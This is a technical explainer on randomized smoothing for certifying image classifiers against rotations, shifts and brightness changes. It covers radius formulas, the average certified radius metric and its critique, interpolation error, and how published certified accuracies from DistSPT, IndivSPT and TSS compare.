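The formula multiplies by σ, so a larger σ seems to give a larger radius. But it also sends more copies to extreme angles, where the network makes more mistakes and p_A falls. The network above, which is right within 60° of upright and wrong beyond, shows both effects. The last column assumes 1,000 votes that match the expected share, with α = 0.001:

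| σ | Share of votes for the right label | Radius if the share were known | Radius from 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | nearly 100% | 59° | 25° |
| 30° | 95.4% | 51° | 44° |
| 60° | 68.3% | 29° | 21° |
| 90° | 49.5% | none | none |

If we knew the vote shares exactly, the smallest σ would be best here. With 1,000 votes, the ceiling limits the certified radius at σ = 10°, and σ = 30° does much better. The best σ therefore depends on the number of votes as well as the network.

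It also depends on how much ordinary accuracy one is willing to give up. In the pixel-noise experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 correctly labelled 67%, 57% and 44% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and only the larger values of σ could certify the larger radii. The trade-off can be milder for rotation. Alfarra and colleagues trained a separate network for each λ, on pictures turned by the same random angles, and the share of pictures certified at the moderate angles they compared hardly depended on λ.

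The theorem assumes a single σ, fixed in advance for all images. Trying several values on one image and keeping the largest radius would create several chances of a false certificate, so the total risk would exceed α unless α were divided among the attempts.

### Why one angle is easier than 150,528 pixel values

Pixel noise adds an independent random number to each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so a typical noisy copy lies about √150,528 × σ, or 388σ, from the original. The certified radius with 100,000 votes is at most 3.81σ. The network therefore has to recognise pictures about a hundred times further from the original than the largest change it can certify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that at moderately high σ, the distribution of noisy pictures hardly overlaps with that of natural ones, so a network trained only on clean photographs may not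 label noisy ones correctly.

With a single angle, the noise and the certified radius are similar in size. About two thirds of the random rotations are smaller than σ, and a label with 84% of the votes has a radius of σ. The rotated copies remain recognisable photographs, so the network can classify them accurately after ordinary training on rotated images.

The advantage comes from having few parameters, and it disappears if one smooths over a more general description of the same movement. Alfarra and colleagues also tried giving every pixel its own random horizontal and vertical displacement, which would cover rotations, shifts and many other distortions at once. This takes 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR-10 picture. The method certified 60% of the pictures for displacements with a total length of 2 pixels, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares of all 2,048 numbers.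 Shifting the whole picture by 2 pixels moves each of its 1,024 pixels by 2, which gives a length of 2 × √1,024, or 64. The certified distortions are therefore mostly too small to see.

### Several parameters in different units

When a transformation has several parameters that add, each can have its own σ. Li and colleagues prove that normal noise protects against every combination of changes γ₁, γ₂ and so on for which

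√((γ₁/σ₁)² + (γ₂/σ₂)² + …) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Dividing each change by its own σ removes the units, so the sum can include both pixels and brightness. The certified set is an ellipse for two parameters and an ellipsoid for more. Multiplying the number on the right by a parameter's σ gives the radius along that parameter in its own units, such as degrees or pixels.

For example, suppose a picture shifts sideways with σ₁ = 4 pixels and changes in brightness with σ₂ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28. On their own, a shift of up to 5.1 pixels or a brightness change of up to 0.128 is covered by the certificate. The certificate also covers a 4-pixel shift combined with a brightness change of 0.07, for which the left-hand side is 1.22, but not with a change of 0.10, for which it is 1.41.

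People usually want a separate range for each parameter. These ranges form a box, and its corners are the hardest points to certify. With six parameters, as for a camera's position and orientation, a limit of 1.28 allows all six to change at once by only 0.52σ each (1.28/√6). Certifying even moderate ranges in six dimensions can therefore require a very high share of votes.

Rotations and shifts do not add, because shifting a picture and then turning it gives a different result from turning it first. Alfarra and colleagues avoid this problem by adding noise to the six numbers of an affine map, a formula that can combine turning, stretching, slanting and shifting, before the software draws the picture. The certificate is then a distance in those six numbers, which has to be converted back into angles, size changes and shifts. On CIFAR-10, covering rotations of up to 10°, size changes of up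 to 20% and shifts of about 5 pixels requires a distance of at least 0.503, and 50.4% of the test pictures were correctly labelled and certified to that distance.

### Larger radii from the same votes

Much recent work tries to certify more of the radius that the true vote shares allow. The simplest loss comes from replacing p_B with 1 − p_A. If one label has 45% of the votes and each of the others has at most 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 11° at σ = 30°, but the simplified one gives no radius because 45% is below half.

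Using the full formula safely is harder because any label might be the true runner-up. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show with a counterexample that splitting the risk α equally between the winner and the runner-up can produce more false certificates than α allows, a mistake they find in earlier papers. The safe method gives each of the c labels a risk of α/c, but with ImageNet's 1,000 labels this makes every bound looser. Delattre and colleagues use the first small batch of votes to put the unlikely labels into one group, which they treat as a single label. On ImageNet this usually left only three to five groups.

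Suppose that, of 10,000 votes, 6,000 go to the winner, 1,500 to the runner-up, 1,400 to a third label and 1,100 to all the others. With α = 0.001 and σ = 30°, the simplified formula gives a radius of about 6°. The full formula gives about 17° if the risk is divided among 1,000 labels and about 18° if among four groups. Most of the improvement comes from tracking the runner-up, and the grouping adds a little more.

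Using the network's probabilities instead of its votes can also increase the certified radius. The theorem still holds when p_A is the average probability that the network gives the winning label. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares ways of bounding such an average. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the measured variance of the probabilities across rotated copies, while Hoeffding's inequality does not. If 1,000 copies have an average probability of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.901 and a radius of 39° at σ = 30°. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives 0.941 and 47°.

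Other methods reduce the number of votes. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses bounds that stay valid while votes are still coming in, so the system can stop as soon as the votes show whether a picture reaches a required radius. If a stop sign only has to be safe up to 10°, the system doesn't need to collect 100,000 votes to find that the radius is 43.5°. The paper also introduces a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound that gives strictly stronger certificates.

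Delattre and colleagues also propose a larger radius that accounts for how smoothly the base classifier itself changes. On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise, it came closer to the accuracy they measured under attack. But they could only estimate the network's local Lipschitz constant by searching for steep places, and a search can miss the steepest one. They therefore present the larger radius as an explanation of why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates show, not as a guarantee.

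## Certified accuracy and average certified radius

A certified radius applies to a single image. To describe a whole classifier, researchers summarise the radii over a test set, usually in one of two ways. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least r. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius, counting the radius as zero for every image that the classifier mislabels or abstains on.

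### Ten road signs

Suppose a smoothed classifier gives these results on ten pictures:

| Picture | True label | Returned label | Radius | Radius counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | 52° | 52° |
| 2 | stop | stop | 41° | 41° |
| 3 | stop | speed limit | 35° | 0° |
| 4 | stop | stop | 18° | 18° |
| 5 | yield | yield | 38° | 38° |
| 6 | yield | yield | 27° | 27° |
| 7 | yield | abstains | none | 0° |
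| 8 | yield | yield | 12° | 12° |
| 9 | speed limit | speed limit | 24° | 24° |
| 10 | speed limit | speed limit | 8° | 8° |

Picture 3 has a valid certificate, but for the wrong label, so it counts as zero. Counting the pictures that reach each radius gives the certified accuracy:

| Radius r | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

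The counted radii add up to 220°, so the ACR is 22°. This is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. Each correctly labelled picture adds a strip one tenth high and as long as its radius, and the strips, stacked with the longest at the bottom, exactly fill the region under the curve:

ACR = ∫ CA(r) dr, from r = 0 upwards

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter call their measure "approximate" certified accuracy because a smoothed classifier's radii are estimated from a sample of votes. Their curves of accuracy against radius fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero, as expected when the sample size limits the largest radius that can be certified.

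Many methods for rotation try to prove that the label holds throughout a fixed interval, such as −10° to 10°, and do not compute a radius. Their certified accuracy is therefore a single number, and they have no ACR. A method that checked the ten signs only for ±20° would report a certified accuracy of 50%.

### Equal averages, different protection

Suppose a camera can tilt by up to 15° and two classifiers both label 100 upright signs correctly. Classifier A certifies every sign to 20°. Classifier B certifies 25 signs to 56° and the other 75 to only 8°. Both have an average certified radius of 20°, but at 15° the certified accuracy is 100% for A and 25% for B. If the camera could tilt by up to 30°, B would be the better choice, because its certified accuracy at 30° is 25% and A's is 0%.

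The average certified radius (ACR) only loosely limits the certified accuracy at a given radius r. That accuracy is at most ACR/r. If no certified radius can exceed C, it is also at least (ACR − r)/(C − r) for r below the ACR. With σ = 30° and 1,000 votes, C is 74°, so an ACR of 20° is compatible with any certified accuracy at 15° from about 8% to 100%.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different amounts of pixel noise. When σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the average certified radius barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.50, but accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 42.4% to 20.8%.

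The mean radius over correctly labelled images only is even more misleading. At σ = 3 it reached 1.80, the highest value in the experiment, while the ACR was 0.32 and accuracy on the worst class was 1.2%.

### The case against ACR

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the base network and claimed a new best result. Seven of the ten relied on ACR for that claim without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

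Their theorem says that a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large ACR. The proof is short:

1. Take a test set with K classes and let the classifier always return the most common one. It is right on at least 1/K of the images.
2. On those images every vote agrees, so with N votes the radius is the sampling ceiling, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).
3. The ACR is therefore at least σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))/K.
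4. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit. The ACR exceeds any chosen M once N is larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem is still correct.)

The ceiling rises so slowly with the number of votes that the theorem matters little in practice when there are many classes. With ten equally common classes and σ = 0.5, a constant classifier would need more than 10²⁹ votes per image to reach an ACR of 0.562, which an ordinary noise-trained CIFAR-10 network achieves in the same paper.

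With two classes the problem is real. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, right on half of a balanced test set, with a useful one that gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every image. Converted to angles with σ = 30° and α = 0.001, and with a last row added for the usual 100,000 votes, their example looks like this:

| Votes per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, useful classifier |
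|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.0° | 16.3° |
| 100 | 22.5° | 22.7° |
| 200 | 27.4° | 27.3° |
| 100,000 | 57° | 38° |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows, although neither classifier has changed. Above 200 votes the constant classifier stays ahead.

It scores higher because the radius grows fastest when the votes are almost unanimous. At σ = 30°, raising an image's share of correct votes from 50% to 51% adds 0.75° to its radius, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 8°. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 23°, about as much as raising another image from 0% to 76%. An increase that leaves the share below 50% adds nothing. The best way to raise ACR is therefore to make the votes more nearly unanimous on images that the network already handles well.

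Sun and colleagues then checked whether training methods had in fact moved in this direction. On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise of σ = 0.5, they compared plain training on noisy images with CAT-RS, a 2023 method that had the best previous ACR, and with a method they designed to exploit the metric. The radii here are ℓ2 distances between images:

| Training | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.75 |
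|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Networks trained with either of the two high-ACR methods mislabel more images than networks trained with plain training. The researchers also used the size of each image's gradient to measure how strongly it affects the network's weights. Images that already had most of their votes right had 0.45 times as strong an effect as the others with plain training, and 4.28 times as strong an effect with CAT-RS.

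The purpose-built method makes three changes to plain training. Partway through, it drops the images for which the network still misclassifies most noisy copies. These made up a fifth of the training set at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1. The larger a remaining image's radius, the more often the method trains on it. The method also searches for noise of the same overall size that makes the network fail, so that the network can still learn from easy images.

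In the published comparison, this method had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. Only its lead at σ = 1 (0.843 against 0.815 for CAT-RS) is clear, because its average over three runs was within about 0.002 of CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, its gain in ACR over plain training was between 85% and 97% of the gain made by the best earlier methods.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues count against the metric more than against the training methods. At σ = 0.5, discarding the hard images without making the other two changes lowered certified accuracy at radius zero by only 0.3 points and raised it at every larger radius measured. At σ = 1 the loss was larger. Certified accuracy fell from 51.5% to 46.8% at radius zero and from 44.1% to 42.1% at 0.25, and rose only at radii of 0.5 and above. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made real progress at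 large radii. But a higher ACR can reflect either this kind of progress or a trade in which some images lose their protection so that others can have more.

They propose two replacements. If everyone uses the same number of votes and the same α, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. If the number of votes varies, they should publish the distribution of p_A, the share of votes for the correct label, measured with about 100,000 votes per image. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for a smaller number of votes without running the network again. For example, to certify a radius of half of σ (15° if σ is 30°) from 100 votes at α = 0.01, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81. In one of their models, 31.6% of images reach that, which is therefore the expected certified accuracy.

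By this standard, one model beats another only if it has more images with p_A above t for every threshold t from 0.5 upwards. In many pairs of models, including plain training and the purpose-built method, neither beats the other.

### From pixel noise to angles

All of these experiments used pixel noise. The formula for the radius is the same when the noise is an angle drawn from a normal distribution. However, no rotation is larger than 180°, so a radius above that adds no protection, and it would make sense to cap radii at 180° before averaging.

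Uniform noise removes much of the problem. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius is λ(2p_A − 1), so each extra percentage point of votes above half adds the same amount to the radius. In the two-class example, the useful classifier then has the larger average certified radius at 50, 100 and 200 votes, and at any larger number. Images whose correct class gets less than half of the votes still add nothing to the average.

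The radius also cannot exceed λ, which makes a high ACR more informative. Alfarra and colleagues report an ACR of 85° on MNIST with λ = 90°. A constant classifier on ten equally common digits could have an ACR of at most 9°. By the lower limit given above, an ACR of 85° implies a certified accuracy of at least 92% at 30°.

The pixel-noise experiments cannot show whether training rotation classifiers for a high ACR neglects hard images. This question matters most where ACR is the main certified result, as it is for changes of viewpoint in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023).

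ACR has remained in use since the critique. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how both ACR and certified accuracy fall when there are fewer votes. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports certified accuracy at separate radii, but chooses each method's noise level by the area under the curve, which is the ACR under another name. (Confusingly, it uses the abbreviation "ACR" for absolute certified accuracy.)

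*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at two radii and the median certified radius. A median is less sensitive than a mean to a few very large radii, but it can reach the sampling ceiling, which is the largest radius that a given number of votes can certify. On one of the paper's datasets, the median was 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These values are exactly the ceilings for 200 votes at α = 0.001, so at that α they depend only on σ and the number of votes.

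### Comparing published figures

Certified accuracy at a stated angle avoids the problems of averaging, but two published figures are comparable only if they were obtained under the same conditions. Three results for CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10° either way show how much these conditions can differ. One is from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), for which Yang, Laurel and colleagues built a fast deterministic verifier, FGV, and trained networks to suit it.

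| Source | Certified accuracy | Test images | Corners | Classifier and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (*TSS*) | 70.6% | 500, picked at random | black outside the central circle | smoothed, α = 0.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues (Super-DeepG) | 65% | first 100 | black where empty | base, deterministic |
| Yang and colleagues (FGV) | 63.2% | all 10,000 | black where empty | base, deterministic |

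The number of test images alone could explain this ranking. If the images are a random sample, a figure near 65% has a margin of error of about 9 points with 100 images, 4 points with 500 and 1 point with 10,000. For example, two of Yang and colleagues' networks scored 65% and 49% on the 100 images that earlier work had used, but 63.2% and 42.3% on the full test set. The second network's scores are for a mixture of small rotations, size changes and changes of contrast and brightness.

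Papers also divide the number of certified images by different totals. DeepG, the 2019 method of Balunović and colleagues, certified 86 of 100 MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30°. That is 86% of all the digits tested, but 87.8% of the 98 that the network labelled correctly when upright. Alfarra and colleagues list 87.8% for DeepG on MNIST and also on CIFAR-10 at ±10°. The CIFAR-10 figure is probably a copying error, because Li and colleagues list 62.5% and Cohen and colleagues got 65% when they reran DeepG.

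When two methods are certified over different rotation ranges, their accuracies can be ranked only if the method with the wider range scores at least as high. A certificate for ±10° also covers ±6.79°, so the 91.8% that Alfarra and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at ±10° is a better result than the 42% they list for Fischer and colleagues at ±6.79°. Alfarra and colleagues mark differences in range in their tables and note that the field has no standard benchmark.

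How a method handles the corners of a rotated image changes the network's input. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, which removes about 21% of a square image but keeps the same content in view at every angle. Yang and colleagues black out only the areas that rotation leaves empty.

Certified accuracy also depends on how well the verifier suits the network. On one CIFAR-10 network without special training, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV certified at most 23% of images for ±10°, while Super-DeepG certified 65%. The verifier's settings matter too. When they divided a 60° range on MNIST into pieces of 1° instead of 6°, Super-DeepG's result rose from 86% to 98%. Clean accuracy on those digits was also 98%, so no verifier could have done better. Readers need the clean accuracy to tell whether a low certified accuracy comes from a weak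 network or from the verifier's proof.

For smoothed classifiers, the noise level has a similar effect. On ImageNet with rotations of up to 30°, *TSS* used pixel noise with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and certified 9.8%, 30.4% and 20.0% of images respectively. Clean accuracy fell from 55.6% to 46.2% and 32.2%. The confidence level, set by α, makes less difference, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. The number of votes matters more, particularly near the ceiling.

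Finally, figures are comparable only if they refer to the same kind of guarantee. Li and colleagues compare their 30.4% on ImageNet with 16% for the method of Fischer and colleagues, but the 16% holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random, while the 30.4% holds against any choice of angle.

The 91.8% reported by Alfarra and colleagues is not directly comparable to the 70.6% in *TSS*, even though both cover the same range of angles on the same dataset, because the two proofs apply to different images. Alfarra and colleagues add the attacker's angle to the random angle and render the image once from the original. *TSS* certifies the already rotated image, which is what a deployed system would receive.

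## Why two rotations are not one, and how the error is bounded

A smoothed classifier rotates its input by random angles and takes a vote over the results, so if someone has already rotated the picture by 15° in software, every vote comes from a picture rotated twice. The theorem for angles relies on two 15° rotations being equal to one 30° rotation, but interpolation makes this only approximately true.

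Take a black picture with one white pixel, 10 columns to the right of the centre. Bilinear interpolation gives these results:

| New pixel | One turn of 30° | Two turns of 15° |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| (8, 5) | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| (9, 6) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| (9, 4) | 0 | 0.13 |
| (8, 4) | 0 | 0.08 |
| (8, 6) | 0 | 0.07 |

One rotation spreads the white dot over three pixels, while two rotations spread it over ten, four of which are too faint to list. The ℓ2 distance between the two results is 0.33, for an image with a single bright pixel.

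The theorem's proof assumes that the labels marked along the line of angles stay in place while the bell curve slides. But the base classifier may label a picture rotated to 30° in two turns differently from one rotated there in a single turn. If it does, the labels along the line change as the curve slides, and the winning label can lose votes faster than the theorem allows.

To test how often this matters, Fischer and colleagues ignored the interpolation error and used the theorem to compute a radius for 30 images from each of several collections. They then looked for random rotations within each image's radius that changed its label. They found such rotations for 14 of the 30 CIFAR-10 images, one ImageNet image, and no images from MNIST or a collection of traffic signs. Blackening everything outside the central circle reduced the CIFAR-10 count to 10, although the radii also shrank. When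 they replaced each double rotation with a single rotation of the original image by the summed angle, all the failures disappeared, so the theorem was sound and the second rotation had caused them.

### Making the classifier ignore the error

Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by putting one smoothed classifier inside another. Let x be the original image, γ the attacker's angle and β one of the random angles.

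1. Find a number E that the interpolation error does not exceed. The ℓ2 distance between T_β(T_γ(x)) and T_(β+γ)(x) must be at most E.
2. Build an inner classifier by adding random noise to the pixels, and require it to have a certified ℓ2 radius of at least E.
3. The picture that was rotated twice then lies within the certified radius of the picture that was rotated once, so the inner classifier gives both the same label.
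4. As far as the inner classifier's labels are concerned, rotations now add. Use it as the base classifier in the theorem for angles, which gives a valid radius in degrees.

The bound E may fail for a small fraction of the random angles β, and the correction ρ to the vote shares accounts for these angles.

To reach a radius of 0.55 in step 2 with pixel noise of σ = 0.3, the network must give the winning label to 96.7% of the noisy copies. With 200 angles and 15,000 noisy copies at each angle, this step requires 3 million runs of the network for one CIFAR-10 picture.

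### Estimating E from a collection of images

DistSPT, the first of their two certified methods, estimates E in advance:

1. Take 1,000 training images and turn them by random angles β. For each, compute an upper limit on the error over every angle γ that the attacker may use. The program does this with interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value for each pixel through the calculation. Splitting the attacker's range into smaller pieces tightens the limits.
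2. Set E slightly above the largest error found.
3. Test E on 1,000 images with 8,000 random angles each. An image passes if the error stays within E for at least 99.9% of the random angles.
4. From the number of images that pass, compute a lower bound on the share q of all such images for which E is large enough.

The individual guarantee then holds for that share of images.

Before classifying, the system also blurs the picture slightly and blackens everything outside a central circle. Much of the interpolation error is fine detail, so the blur removes a good part of it with little loss of accuracy. The remaining errors are still large enough to limit the results. In the table, "agreement needed" is the share of noisy copies that must get the same label for the inner classifier to reach radius E, calculated from the published noise levels. Restricted ImageNet is a 10-class subset of ImageNet.

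| Images | E | Share q | Agreement needed | Clean accuracy, base classifier | Certified accuracy, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 96.4% | 98% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 angles | 0.55 | 99% | 96.7% | 56% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 200 angles | 0.55 | 99% | 96.7% | 56% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 99.2% | 78% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 99.3% | 78% | 50% |
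| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 97.1% | 38% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 99.2% | 38% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 99.3% | 38% | 6% |

On ImageNet, a smaller E gives a higher certified accuracy, but the guarantee covers fewer images. Setting E to 0.95 certifies twice as many test photographs as setting it to 1.35, but 0.95 is too small for up to a quarter of photographs. With σ = 0.5 and 2,500 noisy copies per angle, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.34, just below the largest E, which is probably why the researchers raised σ to 0.55 when E was 1.35.

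Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is how well the base classifier withstands pixel noise. The size of the photographs matters less, since Restricted ImageNet uses photographs of the same size and the same values of E, yet its certified accuracy is about seven to eight times as high.

The ImageNet certificates, including those for the restricted version, formally hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. Computing the worst error over all of the attacker's angles took too long for large photographs, so the researchers used the largest error among 10 random angles instead.

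E also depends on the interpolation rule. Switching from bilinear to bicubic interpolation, which uses more of the surrounding pixels, raises the E needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.55 to 1.10. With bicubic interpolation, an E of 0.55 is large enough for only about 27% of images. A certificate for one interpolation rule can therefore fail for another, even when the resulting images look nearly the same.

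A second version of DistSPT computes a separate E for each test image. These values are usually smaller than an E chosen to suit nearly every image. They average 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy for ±30° then reaches 90% on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 with 50 angles, and 16% on ImageNet with 200. But the calculation of E starts from the unrotated image, so this version gives only a distributional guarantee.

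### Working back to the possible originals

To compute E for a received picture, IndivSPT first finds limits on every pixel of every original that could have produced it.

Suppose a received pixel has brightness 0.9, and the software computed it as 70% of one original pixel and 30% of its neighbours. The neighbours are unknown, but their brightness must lie between 0 and 1. The original pixel was therefore at least (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 0.86. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, but brightness cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit is 1.

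In reality the angle is also unknown, so the weights are too. The program runs through this process:

1. Split the attacker's range into short intervals of angles.
2. For each interval and each received pixel, find the small box in the original that the pixel's value could have come from.
3. Use the least favourable point in the box to compute limits on the original pixels around it.
4. Each original pixel contributes to several received ones. Combine the limits from all of them and keep only the values that satisfy every one.
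5. If no value is left for some pixel, the attacker cannot have used an angle in that interval, and the program drops it.
6. Repeat the calculation, using the new limits for the neighbours in place of 0 and 1.

In one example, Fischer and colleagues take an angle between 23° and 26° and find that one original pixel has a brightness of at least 0.73. In their experiments they repeated step 6 ten times, although most of the improvement came from the first few rounds. They then bounded the interpolation error over all the remaining originals.

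On MNIST this works well for small rotations. IndivSPT certified the label in 81% of cases for digits that an attacker had turned by up to 10°, and finding the error bound took 0.26 seconds per image. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction were harder. The smoothed classifier labelled 75% of the shifted digits correctly and certified 59%. The analysis took 14 seconds, because the program could rule out fewer of the possible originals.

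The method fails on ImageNet because the limits on the original pixels are so loose that E is around 40, while a usable value would be 2 or less. This is probably because photographs contain many mid-tones. With the weights used above, a received brightness of 0 means the original pixel was exactly 0, but a brightness of 0.5 allows anything from 0.29 to 0.71. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, so most of its pixels are easy to recover. The researchers point out that a person can still easily recognise the recovered ImageNet pictures, which suggests there is room for better bounds.

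All the DistSPT and IndivSPT figures here come from a revised version of the paper. The version published at NeurIPS in 2020 had different figures because of a programming error, which Maurice Weber and Linyi Li, two of the researchers behind *TSS*, pointed out. Li and colleagues thank Adel Bibi, who co-wrote *DeformRS*, for finding a bug in their own first implementation. Both errors were in the software that issued the certificates, where they can occur even if the theorem is correct.

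### Transformations that do combine exactly

Li and colleagues separate the transformations that cause this problem from those that don't. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice, with any two parameters, gives the same image as applying it once with some other parameter. The rule for finding that parameter must also be smooth and reversible. If the new parameter is the sum of the two old ones, the transformation is additive.

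Gaussian blur is additive when its strength is measured as the square of the blur radius, so blurs of strength 4 and 5 make one blur of strength 9. Shifts are additive in the researchers' version, which rounds them to whole pixels and fills the borders with a reflection of the picture. Shifts with black borders are not additive, because a second shift cannot restore content that has left the frame.

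A change of contrast and brightness is resolvable but not additive. Write it as x ↦ eᵏ(x + b), where b is the change in brightness and k sets the contrast. Applying it with k₁ and b₁ and then with k₂ and b₂ gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂)

This is a single change with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂. The contrast parameters add, while the second brightness change is rescaled by the first contrast change. (All of this ignores the clipping that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.)

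For resolvable transformations, smoothing over the parameter doesn't require a bound on interpolation error. Rotation and scaling are not resolvable, so they need another method.

### Covering every angle with small balls

The method of Li and colleagues for rotation doesn't smooth over angles at all. Its classifier adds random noise to the pixels of the picture it receives and takes a vote. Since it never turns its input, no picture is rotated twice. The proof for one image and one range of angles goes like this:

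1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and turn the original to each of them.
2. Certify each turned picture against pixel noise. All of them must get the same label as the original. Let R be the smallest of their certified ℓ2 radii.
3. Find a number M such that every rotated picture in the range, at any angle, is within distance M of one of the N samples.
4. If M < R, every rotated picture lies inside the certified ball around some sample and has the same label.

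A chain of small balls can cover the curve an image traces as it rotates, though no single ball of useful size can. For the earlier example, a half-black, half-white image 224 pixels wide, a very small rotation moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 17 per degree. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.64, so each ball covers about 0.04° on either side of its centre, and covering 60° takes about 800 balls.

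To compute M, the program samples n finer angles between each pair of neighbouring angles. It turns the picture to each finer angle and measures the squared distance from the result to the nearer of the two pictures at the neighbouring angles. To bound the squared distance between the finer angles, it uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the squared distance can change per unit of angle.

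Suppose the squared distance is 0.20 at one fine angle and 0.22 at the next, and that it can change by at most 0.04 over the step between them. It would peak at 0.23, the average of the two values plus half of 0.04, if it rose and then fell at the maximum rate. The published formula adds the full 0.04 to the average, which gives a slightly looser but still safe bound of 0.25. M is the square root of the largest such bound anywhere in the range. If that bound were 0.25, M would be 0.5, and a certified radius of 0.64 would be enough.

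With 556 angles at the first level and 200 in each gap, the program examines about 111,000 angles but needs votes from the network at only 556. At the finer angles it only rotates and compares pictures, and on CIFAR-10 calculating M took less than 2 seconds per image. M does not depend on the network, so researchers can compute it once for a test set and reuse it for other networks.

The formula for L adds up one term for each pixel and colour:

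2 × d × c × m

Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the picture. As the picture turns, the point that supplies the pixel's value moves along an arc at d pixels per radian. The number c is the largest difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels along that arc, and m is the largest brightness. Pixels far from the centre and near sharp edges therefore contribute most. The calculation also depends on the black disc border mentioned earlier. Without it, pixels near the corners could jump from picture content to fill colour, and no finite L would bound the change.

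At each of the N angles, the program draws noisy copies in batches and stops the vote as soon as it is certain that the radius exceeds M. If one angle fails, the image has no certificate and the program skips the rest. Certification usually took less than 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also call M an interpolation error, but M measures how far apart two single rotations of the original can be, whereas E measures the difference between one rotation and two. More samples can make M as small as one likes but cannot reduce E. This is a major advantage of the newer method, although it gives only a distributional guarantee.

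### What TSS certified

These are the certified accuracies for rotation, alone and in combination, with two resolvable transformations for comparison:

| Change to the picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to ±10° | 70.6% | not reported |
| Rotation up to ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation up to ±30° and brightness up to ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| The same, plus pixel changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
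| Brightness alone, up to ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Shifts of up to 20 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 100 pixels (ImageNet) | 80.8% | 50.0% |

On MNIST, the method certified 97.4% of digits for rotations of up to 50° either way.

For CIFAR-10 at ±30°, the 63.6% is well above DistSPT's 19% to 25%. The proof accounts for only part of the difference, because the two groups trained their networks differently, and DistSPT also offers an individual guarantee for most images.

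Widening the rotation range on CIFAR-10 from ±10° to ±30° lowers certified accuracy by only 7 points. Most images that can be certified for small angles can also be certified for larger ones, presumably because the main difficulty is pixel noise, which is present at every angle.

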